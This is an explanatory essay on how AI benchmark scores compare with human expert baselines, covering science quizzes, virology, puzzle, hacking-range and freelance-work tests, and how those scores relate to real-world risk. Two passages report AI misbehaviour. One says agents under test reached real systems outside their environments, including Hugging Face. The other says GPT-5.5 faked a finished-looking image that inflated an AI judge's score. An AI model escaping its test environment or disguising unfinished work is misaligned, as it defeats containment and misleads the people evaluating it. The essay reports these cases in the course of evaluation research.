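In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that the company's o1 model exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a science benchmark released the year before. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

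According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even though they had unrestricted web access and used it for over half an hour on average. The gap is good evidence that the questions require training that a web search can't easily replace.

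The experts' score rises to 74% after an adjustment for clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. That is a reasonable estimate of what a more careful expert would score, but comparing it with a model's score favours the experts, because evaluators don't usually make the same adjustment for a model's careless errors.

Evaluators now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Those experts' scores on the subset are therefore not a fair baseline, because most of the questions they failed were left out. If the rule had been strict, they would have scored 100%. LabIndex, an unsigned index of benchmarks, gives their score as 81.3%, so some questions probably got in under a looser rule.

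New experts don't have this advantage. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, a news report that Human Progress reposted.

| Experts | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkers | Full set | 65% |
| Original checkers, after discounting recognised mistakes | Full set | 74% |
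| Original checkers | Diamond, which their answers helped to select | 81.3% |
| PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | just under 70% |

A model that scores 72% on Diamond does better than the experts in two of these rows and worse than those in the other two. Sources can also quote a figure from the wrong row. For example, Artificial Analysis says PhD experts achieve 65% on Diamond, but that is their score on the full benchmark.

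o1 scored 77.3% with one answer per question, and 78.0% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. It did far better in physics (92.8%) than in biology (69.2%) or chemistry (64.7%). Without the experts' scores in each subject, its overall lead doesn't show that it beat the chemists at chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

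Models have since passed all four expert scores. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. LLM Reference, citing Epoch AI's data, gives 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. That is 15 points above the highest expert score and 31 above the lowest, so the choice of baseline now affects only the size of the models' lead.

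### Why virologists averaged 22% on a virology test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it.

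The virologists who took the test answered questions in areas where they had declared expertise. TIME reported that they averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. *AISN #52*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, adds that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. The 94% figure is more informative than the averages because it compares o3 with each virologist on the same kind of question. It also makes it hard to argue that the experts did badly only because the questions were outside their fields.

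Experts could average only 22% on a test written by experts because the writer of a question only has to know the answer to that one. The test partly covers tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the laboratory bench and rarely write down. A virologist who spent months working out why her cell cultures kept dying can turn that experience into a question that few of her colleagues could answer. Suppose 100 virologists write three questions each, and each can answer her own three and 20% of everyone else's. Each question has at least one person in the group who can answer it, but a virologist who takes a test made of other people's questions will score 20%.

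The review doesn't prevent this, because checking a proposed answer is easier than coming up with it, so reviewers can approve a question they would have answered incorrectly. SecureBio also wanted questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, which tends to exclude the textbook knowledge that most virologists share.

Experts may also score low on average because some of the official answers are wrong or debatable. Specialists disagree with the answer key almost four times in five, which is a reason to doubt it somewhat. o3's score is modest evidence in the key's favour, since a model would be unlikely to match the private opinions of many different question writers so often if those opinions had no basis.

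Developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) ranks a model called Beam among the highest-performing on it, but counts only the questions without images. Those make up 107 of the 279 questions, and experts scored 21.1% on them. Beam's result is therefore not comparable with o3's 43.8% on the whole benchmark. The total of 279 suggests that the questions have also changed since SecureBio described the test.

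The virologists scored 22.1% working alone, whereas a virologist with a failing experiment can usually ask colleagues. If ten virologists each had an independent 22.1% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one would be right 92% of the time, although the group would still have to recognise the right answer.

### An average person or a whole panel

The difference between one person and a group is easiest to see in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles need no special knowledge, so they are not expert-level, but its makers published unusually full results for people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

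Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report on 407 people who tried candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $150 per session and another $5 for every puzzle they solved. The same testing produced four different summaries:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, including those at puzzles that were later rejected | 62% |
| Successful attempts after the puzzles had been selected | 66% |
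| Average success per puzzle after selection | 75% |
| Selected puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

Pooling all attempts gives more weight to the puzzles that more people tried. Suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while eight people try another and four solve it. The pooled success rate is 60%, because six of the ten attempts succeeded, but the average of the two puzzles' success rates (100% and 50%) is 75%.

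The 100% largely results from how Chollet and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some or all of it within their first two tries. If ten people attempted a puzzle that each had a 20% chance of solving, it would pass this test 62% of the time. Two people's success shows that a puzzle can be solved, but a typical person might well fail it.

The 75% is the best of these figures to compare with one model's score, because evaluators usually average a model's results by task too. The 100% describes a team, so its closest equivalent would be a panel of several models, or one model with several attempts, that gets credit for a puzzle whenever enough attempts succeed. A model that averaged 85% would score well above the average test-taker but below the panel, so newspapers could disagree about whether it had beaten humans.

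The original version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, also has both kinds of result. *H-ARC* (2024) gives a team's score of 98.8% on the public tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of about ten people recruited online solved it within three tries. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions two people who tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Their scores can be compared with one model's, but two people are a very small sample, and Chollet and colleagues associate scores above 97% with people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution.

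### What evaluators report about their experts

In 2025, Wei and colleagues published a position paper on how to conduct and report human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that cites the paper, has its own checklist, under which evaluators should state the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Evaluators should also describe the test conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences from the model's test. They should justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. Evaluators without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

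*ABC-Bench*, a later study by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), covers most of these points. The benchmark has three tasks that combine biology with programming, including writing code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The human participants had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They weren't allowed to use AI, and the researchers checked this with screenshots and by comparing the submissions with models' answers.

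The results of 9 to 13 people counted for each of the three tasks, and their mean scores were 33%, 22% and 20%. Every model tested scored higher than the median participant on all three tasks. The models' scores were averaged over ten runs and corrected for refusals.

Liu and colleagues describe the baseline in enough detail to show its weak points. The participants spent 175 hours on roughly 35 submissions, or about five hours per submission. Most must have used nearly all the time they had, and might have scored higher with more. The pay comes to about $40 an hour, which may not attract the best people in the field. Some participants lost points through programming errors rather than gaps in their knowledge of biology, although the researchers corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring. Beating the median can also be easier than beating the mean. If five people score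 0%, 0%, 10%, 20% and 80%, a model that scores 15% is above their median of 10% but below their mean of 22%.

*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, gave each human participant questions in their own area. About 74% of the participants had doctorates, and the published percentages are consistent with a group of 39 people. Participants followed the same procedure as the models, answering once unaided and again after receiving background information.

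Less is known about the participants in other recent baselines. *Think Fast* (2026) reports 733 attempts by people from the researchers' professional networks. It does not report how many people made them, because its two sets of records had no common way to identify participants. People who know AI researchers professionally are also unlikely to be typical of any profession.

Some benchmarks take their human scores from older studies. *CogArena* (2026) took most of its baselines from data psychologists had collected for their own experiments, and it warns readers not to treat them as results for people on the same platform. In one task, the benchmark's images are probably easier than the photographs in the original experiment, so people would likely score above the baseline, and models look better against it than they should.

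### Effort and practice

Low pay or boredom can lower a human baseline much as poor elicitation lowers a model's score. People who tested the puzzle games of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) received $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few still clicked through the games with hardly any effort. Including such people makes sense if the aim is to describe how paid participants perform, but not if it is to measure what people can do.

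Practice can raise a score. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), people attempted each web task twice, first without having seen it ("cold") and then again ("warm"). When a task had both an original and a harder version, different people did each version, so that nobody could benefit from having done the easier one. The four people who did most of the work were research collaborators, though none worked on a website they had designed. A model that starts each attempt with no memory of the last is best compared with the cold attempts, unless the evaluators let it try again.

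Human and model effort can be hard to measure in the same units. A person who reads 250 words a minute reads roughly 20,000 tokens in an hour. A model with a budget of 50 million tokens can process 2,500 times as much, although much of that may be the same text read again. Money is an easier common measure. The $200 that an expert earned for one ABC-Bench task would pay for about 20 of AISI's hacking runs at their average cost.

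### Equal conditions or each at its best

A comparison between people and models is fairer when both get the same tasks, tools, scoring and number of tries, because any difference in their scores then depends more on the solvers and less on the test. OpenAI did this when it entered a model based on o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Like the contestants, the model had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 solutions to each. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Only the score of 213 can be fairly compared with the students' scores, because they were also limited to 50 submissions per problem.

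But identical conditions can also be unfair. A time limit that forces a person to rush may not affect a model at all, and taking away an engineer's software would test a situation that never occurs at work. These are reasons to compare each side at its practical best. An employer choosing between an engineer and a model wants to know how well each will do the job with the usual tools, at a price the employer can afford.

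*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about reading sensor data from industrial robots, had a single robotics expert answer 60 questions with no time limit. The expert took two days and used analysis software they had built for the task. The models answered the same questions without tools.

| Questions about | Expert with own software | Best model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's current state | 96% | 71% |
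| The effects of an event | 98% | 66% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 63% | 68% |

The expert's scores show that the first two kinds of question can be answered from the data, which is what the researchers wanted to establish. But the gap between the expert's scores and the models' reflects differences in tools as well as skill. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model tools. A calculation tool added about 20 points on the simplest questions where the model used it, but a forecasting tool lowered scores on other questions, and overall the model did no better than without tools. Tools may still explain part of the gap, since a different set, or a model that used them more selectively, might have produced a different result.

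"Practical best" also has to include cost. Chollet and colleagues report that in late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. For the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, they paid people at most about $14 per correct solution. The model could reach 88%, but at a price that made it impractical for solving puzzles.

Matched conditions are better for testing whether a model is as good as people at a particular skill, while practical conditions are better for deciding who should do the work. Either comparison requires evaluators to publish the conditions for both the model and the people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that companies' reports also described the model's conditions poorly, and recommended that developers document in detail how they elicited its performance.

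## Whether test success carries over to realistic conditions

Before a model attempts a benchmark task, evaluators set the goal, collect the files, install the tools and remove anything that would make the result hard to score. Real work rarely comes so well prepared, so an accurate success rate on the test can still be a poor guide to how well the model would do the job the test imitates.

Most tests are shorter than the real tasks they represent. A capture-the-flag task covers a few skills, while a real attack, experiment or commission is a long chain of steps in which an early mistake can ruin the rest. A benchmark also states its goal exactly, whereas a client may not know what she wants until she has seen a draft. Most security exercises have no opponent and don't penalize a clumsy move that would set off an alarm in a real company. Tests on a computer require no manual skill and seldom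 involve other people, though professionals spend much of their time consulting, persuading or waiting for others.

These omissions usually make a test easier than the job, but some can make it harder. Outside a test, a user can answer a model's questions and correct its mistakes, and an attacker who can't break into one network can try another. Only experiments can show how far a success rate carries over, and researchers have run them in hacking, laboratory biology and office work.

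### From single exercises to whole networks

A cyber range includes the long chain of steps that shorter tests leave out. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues describe the attack as 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones.

An AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those 22 steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need, so the other ten contain more than half of the work. The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate, since AISI's April page gives 20 hours for the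 same cyber range.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

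A month later, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates closely, but the checkpoint did much better on isolated exercises. It had solved AISI's six longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt, with a fortieth of the token budget. The checkpoint completed Cooling Tower less often than The Last Ones even though Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to which network is harder.

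### What 3 completed runs in 10 imply about each step

If a model has the same chance p of completing each of n steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the whole chain is:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

For 32 steps and a 30% completion rate, p, the chance of completing each step, is the 32nd root of 0.3, or 96.3%. For the newer checkpoint's 60% completion rate, p is 98.4%. By this calculation, the chance of failing a step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%, which doubled the completion rate. A model that completed each step only 73% of the time would finish the range about once in 24,000 attempts.

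The calculation shows why high success rates on single tasks don't guarantee success on a long chain. But it would be wrong to conclude that Mythos Preview gets 96% of its actions right. A failed action does not end the attempt, because the model can notice the failure and try something else. If each try at a step succeeds with probability q and the model has r tries, then:

chance of completing the step = 1 − (1 − q)^r

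With three tries per step, a q of 67% is enough to reach 96.3%. With five tries, 48% is enough. A model that fails about half its tries can therefore complete a 32-step attack fairly often if it recovers well. These figures assume that the tries are independent, which is also too simple. A model that has misunderstood the network may repeat the same mistake until it runs out of tokens.

Steps also differ in difficulty. One step with a 30% chance of success and 31 certain ones would produce the same 3 completed runs in 10. The average number of steps completed gives some indication of which steps are harder. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success and a run stopped at its first failed step, the unsuccessful runs would complete about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18, because the three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220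 steps completed across all ten. This suggests that the harder steps come late in the chain, though seven runs are weak evidence.

The completion rate on a larger network would depend on how difficulty is spread across the steps. If all steps are equally hard, doubling their number to 64 would reduce a 30% completion rate to 9%, but if one hard step causes all the failures, adding 32 easy ones would leave the rate at 30%.

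Retries also carry much less risk on a range than in a real attack. AISI's two ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. Suppose a model has up to three tries at each step, each with a 67% chance of success. If each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, the completion rate drops from 30% to 16%. If the chance of an alert is 20%, it drops to about 3%. A model might make fewer mistakes that trigger alerts if it had a reason to avoid them.

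AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### A hardened network

AISI and the security company SpecterOps built the next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. AISI had planted a route to the goal in the earlier ranges, but nobody knew in advance whether Zero Energy had a complete route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found none, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. The range's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for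 administrators, and software that watches the computers for signs of attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

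| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Engadget's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of the median time.

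These results answer one objection to the earlier ranges, that a model might succeed only where the evaluators have left it a way to do so. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid being caught. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked the security updates released since September. OpenAI's safeguards were off too, so ordinary customers could not expect the same help from the public version.

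A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the beginning, though without passwords or other credentials. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing computers first. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the error alone can't explain the Astra models' success. But without the error, some of their runs might have failed at the initial break-in.

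Every run used the same misconfigured network, so even 12 successes out of 12 are weak evidence of what share of company networks GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise.

Some of the differences from a real company made the test harder. Zero Energy had no old, forgotten systems and no employees who might be careless with a password, both of which often help attackers. The models had no internet access or human guidance. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them.

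Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests at several degrees of realism: isolated challenges, whole simulated attacks (CyScenarioBench) and the search for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware (FrontierCyber). GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 isolated challenges at least once. On the other two suites, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was far from perfect.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
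|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Part of the drop from the isolated challenges comes from the scoring. A challenge counted among the 20 if the model succeeded at least once, while the CyScenarioBench figure is an average success rate. Still, the Elite results show that GPT-6 Astra had room to improve at hacking, though the isolated challenges alone might suggest it had almost none.

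Some of the skill AI models show in tests carries over to the real world. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* describes this in general terms, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it happened to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Novices in a laboratory

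A hacking agent carries out its own plans, but in laboratory biology a person has to understand the model's advice and act on it. o3 scored about twice as high as virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it was answering questions written by experts, and nobody had to try out its suggestions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3 and other models of that time helped beginners do laboratory work.

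Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Hong and colleagues had chosen these companies' models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

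The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, with goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Three core tasks, done in order, represented the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

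Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

The trial found no statistically significant difference, but that does not show that the models made no difference. If the true completion rate with only the internet is 6.6%, the interval allows for a rate between 1.6% and 17% with AI models. The models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

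The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had intended because so few people in either group succeeded. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the observed rate without models was 6.6%. At that rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

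The trial is strong evidence against a large effect. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the sequence. Only 4 of the 77 did, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 13%. Models from mid-2025 did not enable a quarter of these novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks, even though the same generation of models outscored experts on written tests.

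Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. Pooling helps because many more people completed single tasks than the whole sequence. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, and the estimate applies to a typical task rather than the whole sequence. It suggests a modest benefit, though no benefit is still quite possible.

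The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, one of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance in the full sample, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks. A score based only on who finished the core sequence would not show any of these differences.

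Several things could explain why good test scores led to so little. A beginner may follow bad advice for days when a virologist would spot the error and ask a sharper question. The models often gave wrong answers about the genetic material and supplies needed for one of the tasks, and people with AI models requested the right materials no more often than people without them. Novices also put far less effort than evaluators into getting the best performance out of a model. Four in ten never showed a model an image, and the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 2% of what AISI allows for a single attempt at The Last Ones. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone probably would not have closed the gap.

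Manual skill probably also contributed to the gap between tests and practice, but it can't be the whole explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Yet growing cells, which depends heavily on technique, was easier for beginners than Hong and colleagues had expected, and it was the task where AI seemed to help most.

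The trial was itself an artificial test. Success was easier because the laboratory was fully equipped, some tasks were simpler than the real procedures, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But participants could not ask an experienced person for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A determined group would not face the limits on home study or time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could enable.

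### Single documents and whole projects

Two benchmarks of professional work published in October 2025 had results that seemed to contradict each other. The best model matched or beat human experts almost half the time on one benchmark, while the best AI agent did so on one project in 40 on the other.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks collected from people in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years of experience. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a piece of work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the human expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest score of any model in the original study.

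*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole projects, such as an animated advertisement, an architectural design or a video game. Most were bought from freelancers who had already completed them. The agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver everything the freelancer had delivered. Three people then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it met the brief as well as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

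| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A requested piece of work | A whole freelance project |
| Tasks scored in the first study | 220 | 240 |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5's score in October 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 took both tests, so differences between models can't explain the gap.

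The length of the projects does not seem to explain models' failures on the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and worse as the tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports later results on the Remote Labor Index, found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly with human working time. Writing code or making digital art might take a person hours and a model minutes, while models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

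The kind of work probably explains more. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. The freelance projects include far more three-dimensional design, video and audio. To check such work, an agent has to open it in the right program and look at or listen to it, and in 2025 agents were bad at this. Some delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. The agents' few successes were mostly in sound editing, images, writing and code for interactive charts.

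A project also usually has several parts that must all be usable and fit together, so one missing or damaged file can be enough for a client to reject it. Long chains of steps cause the same difficulty in hacking.

A deliverable failed only if at least two of its three evaluators rejected it, so the low score is not the result of a few harsh judges. Mazeika and colleagues also report that pairs of evaluators agreed 94% of the time. High agreement is expected when almost everything fails, though, because two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time. On GDPval, where models and people were closely matched, experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

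### What a near-tie with experts is worth

GDPval tasks come with all the instructions a model needs, and someone has to write those instructions. To test how much they matter, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find figures in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context, which professionals often have to do before they can start the work.

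Someone also has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time an expert would need to try a model once, review its work, and do the task personally if the work isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On average, the expert would take 404 minutes to do a task without the model and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, 90 times less than the expert, but did well enough on only 39% of tasks. If the expert reviews every output and redoes the tasks the model fails, each task takes about 360 minutes on average, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. The model saves time only if its success rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

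The formula somewhat understates the models' usefulness because it assumes that an expert discards any work that loses the comparison. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 23% as better than the human's work and most of the rest as acceptable but weaker. They rated 29% as unfit for use. By that standard, roughly four fifths of all GPT-5's work was usable. An expert who can improve a decent draft will therefore save more time than the formula predicts.

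However, the experts considered about 3% of the losing entries catastrophic, or about one in 55 pieces of work overall, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. The formula leaves out the harm from such mistakes, and in medicine or finance a single one could outweigh all the time saved.

### Later results on freelance projects

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2%. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety had tested three newer models, of which GPT-5.5 passed on 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5.

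The success rate rose from 2.5% partly because the models improved and partly because the Center for AI Safety found ways to get more out of them. It gave the agents a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would until the first agent had fixed it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two models had $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token. Nobody has published how much each change contributed, so it is unclear how the models of October 2025 would have done with the same help.

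The newest models also got better at producing work that looks finished. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have come from the project's three-dimensional model, which was crude and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have accepted it. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human decisions on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. An automatic scorer that was accurate for one generation of models can therefore greatly overstate how much of the work the next one can do.

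Models have scored higher on other recent tests of long professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 tasks with verifiable results. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4%, so it often gets much of the way through a task it does not finish. These tasks differ from the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the scores don't show how the same models would do on that test.

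The Remote Labor Index excludes work that depends on talking to people, such as tutoring and project management, and GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between individuals. A model could score 100% on either benchmark and still be bad at such work. But leaving people out also removes help that a model would have in practice. A freelancer can ask the client to explain an unclear brief and can revise a draft the client doesn't like, whereas the tested models had to deliver finished work without hearing from the client.

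## What a success rate says about risk

A success rate measures capability, which is what a model can do under particular conditions. Risk is how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A model could solve every task in a hacking benchmark and still add nothing to the risk of cyberattacks, if no attacker had access to it or if every attacker who did would have succeeded without it. A model with a mediocre score could add a lot of risk by helping thousands of unskilled criminals past the one step they can't manage alone.

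### From capability to harm

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation calculate risk by breaking an accident into factors and estimating each one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do the same for AI. For deliberate misuse, they use four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

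A benchmark score bears most directly on the chance of success, but a model can change all four factors. Someone who could never write malware may become an attacker, and a group that automates its work can make more attempts. Because the factors multiply, a model that raised each by a quarter would make expected harm 2.4 times as high. If defenders then halved the chance of success, expected harm would fall to 1.2 times its original level.

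The number of attackers differs greatly between fields and depends on motives, money and fear of prosecution, which benchmarks don't measure. Cybercrime is an industry, so criminals adopt better tools immediately. Biological attacks are very rare, and Murray and colleagues note that their absence in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk so far. Equal scores in hacking and biology therefore don't imply equal risk.

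Attackers also need access to the model. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its Zero Energy tests. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections, with extra vetting for customers who want wider access. Such protections reduce risk without changing what the model can do, but they matter less once an equally capable model is available without them. AISI estimated in July 2026 that downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months previously. The Decoder reports that the safeguards on downloadable models are easy to bypass. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects downloadable models to match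 GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

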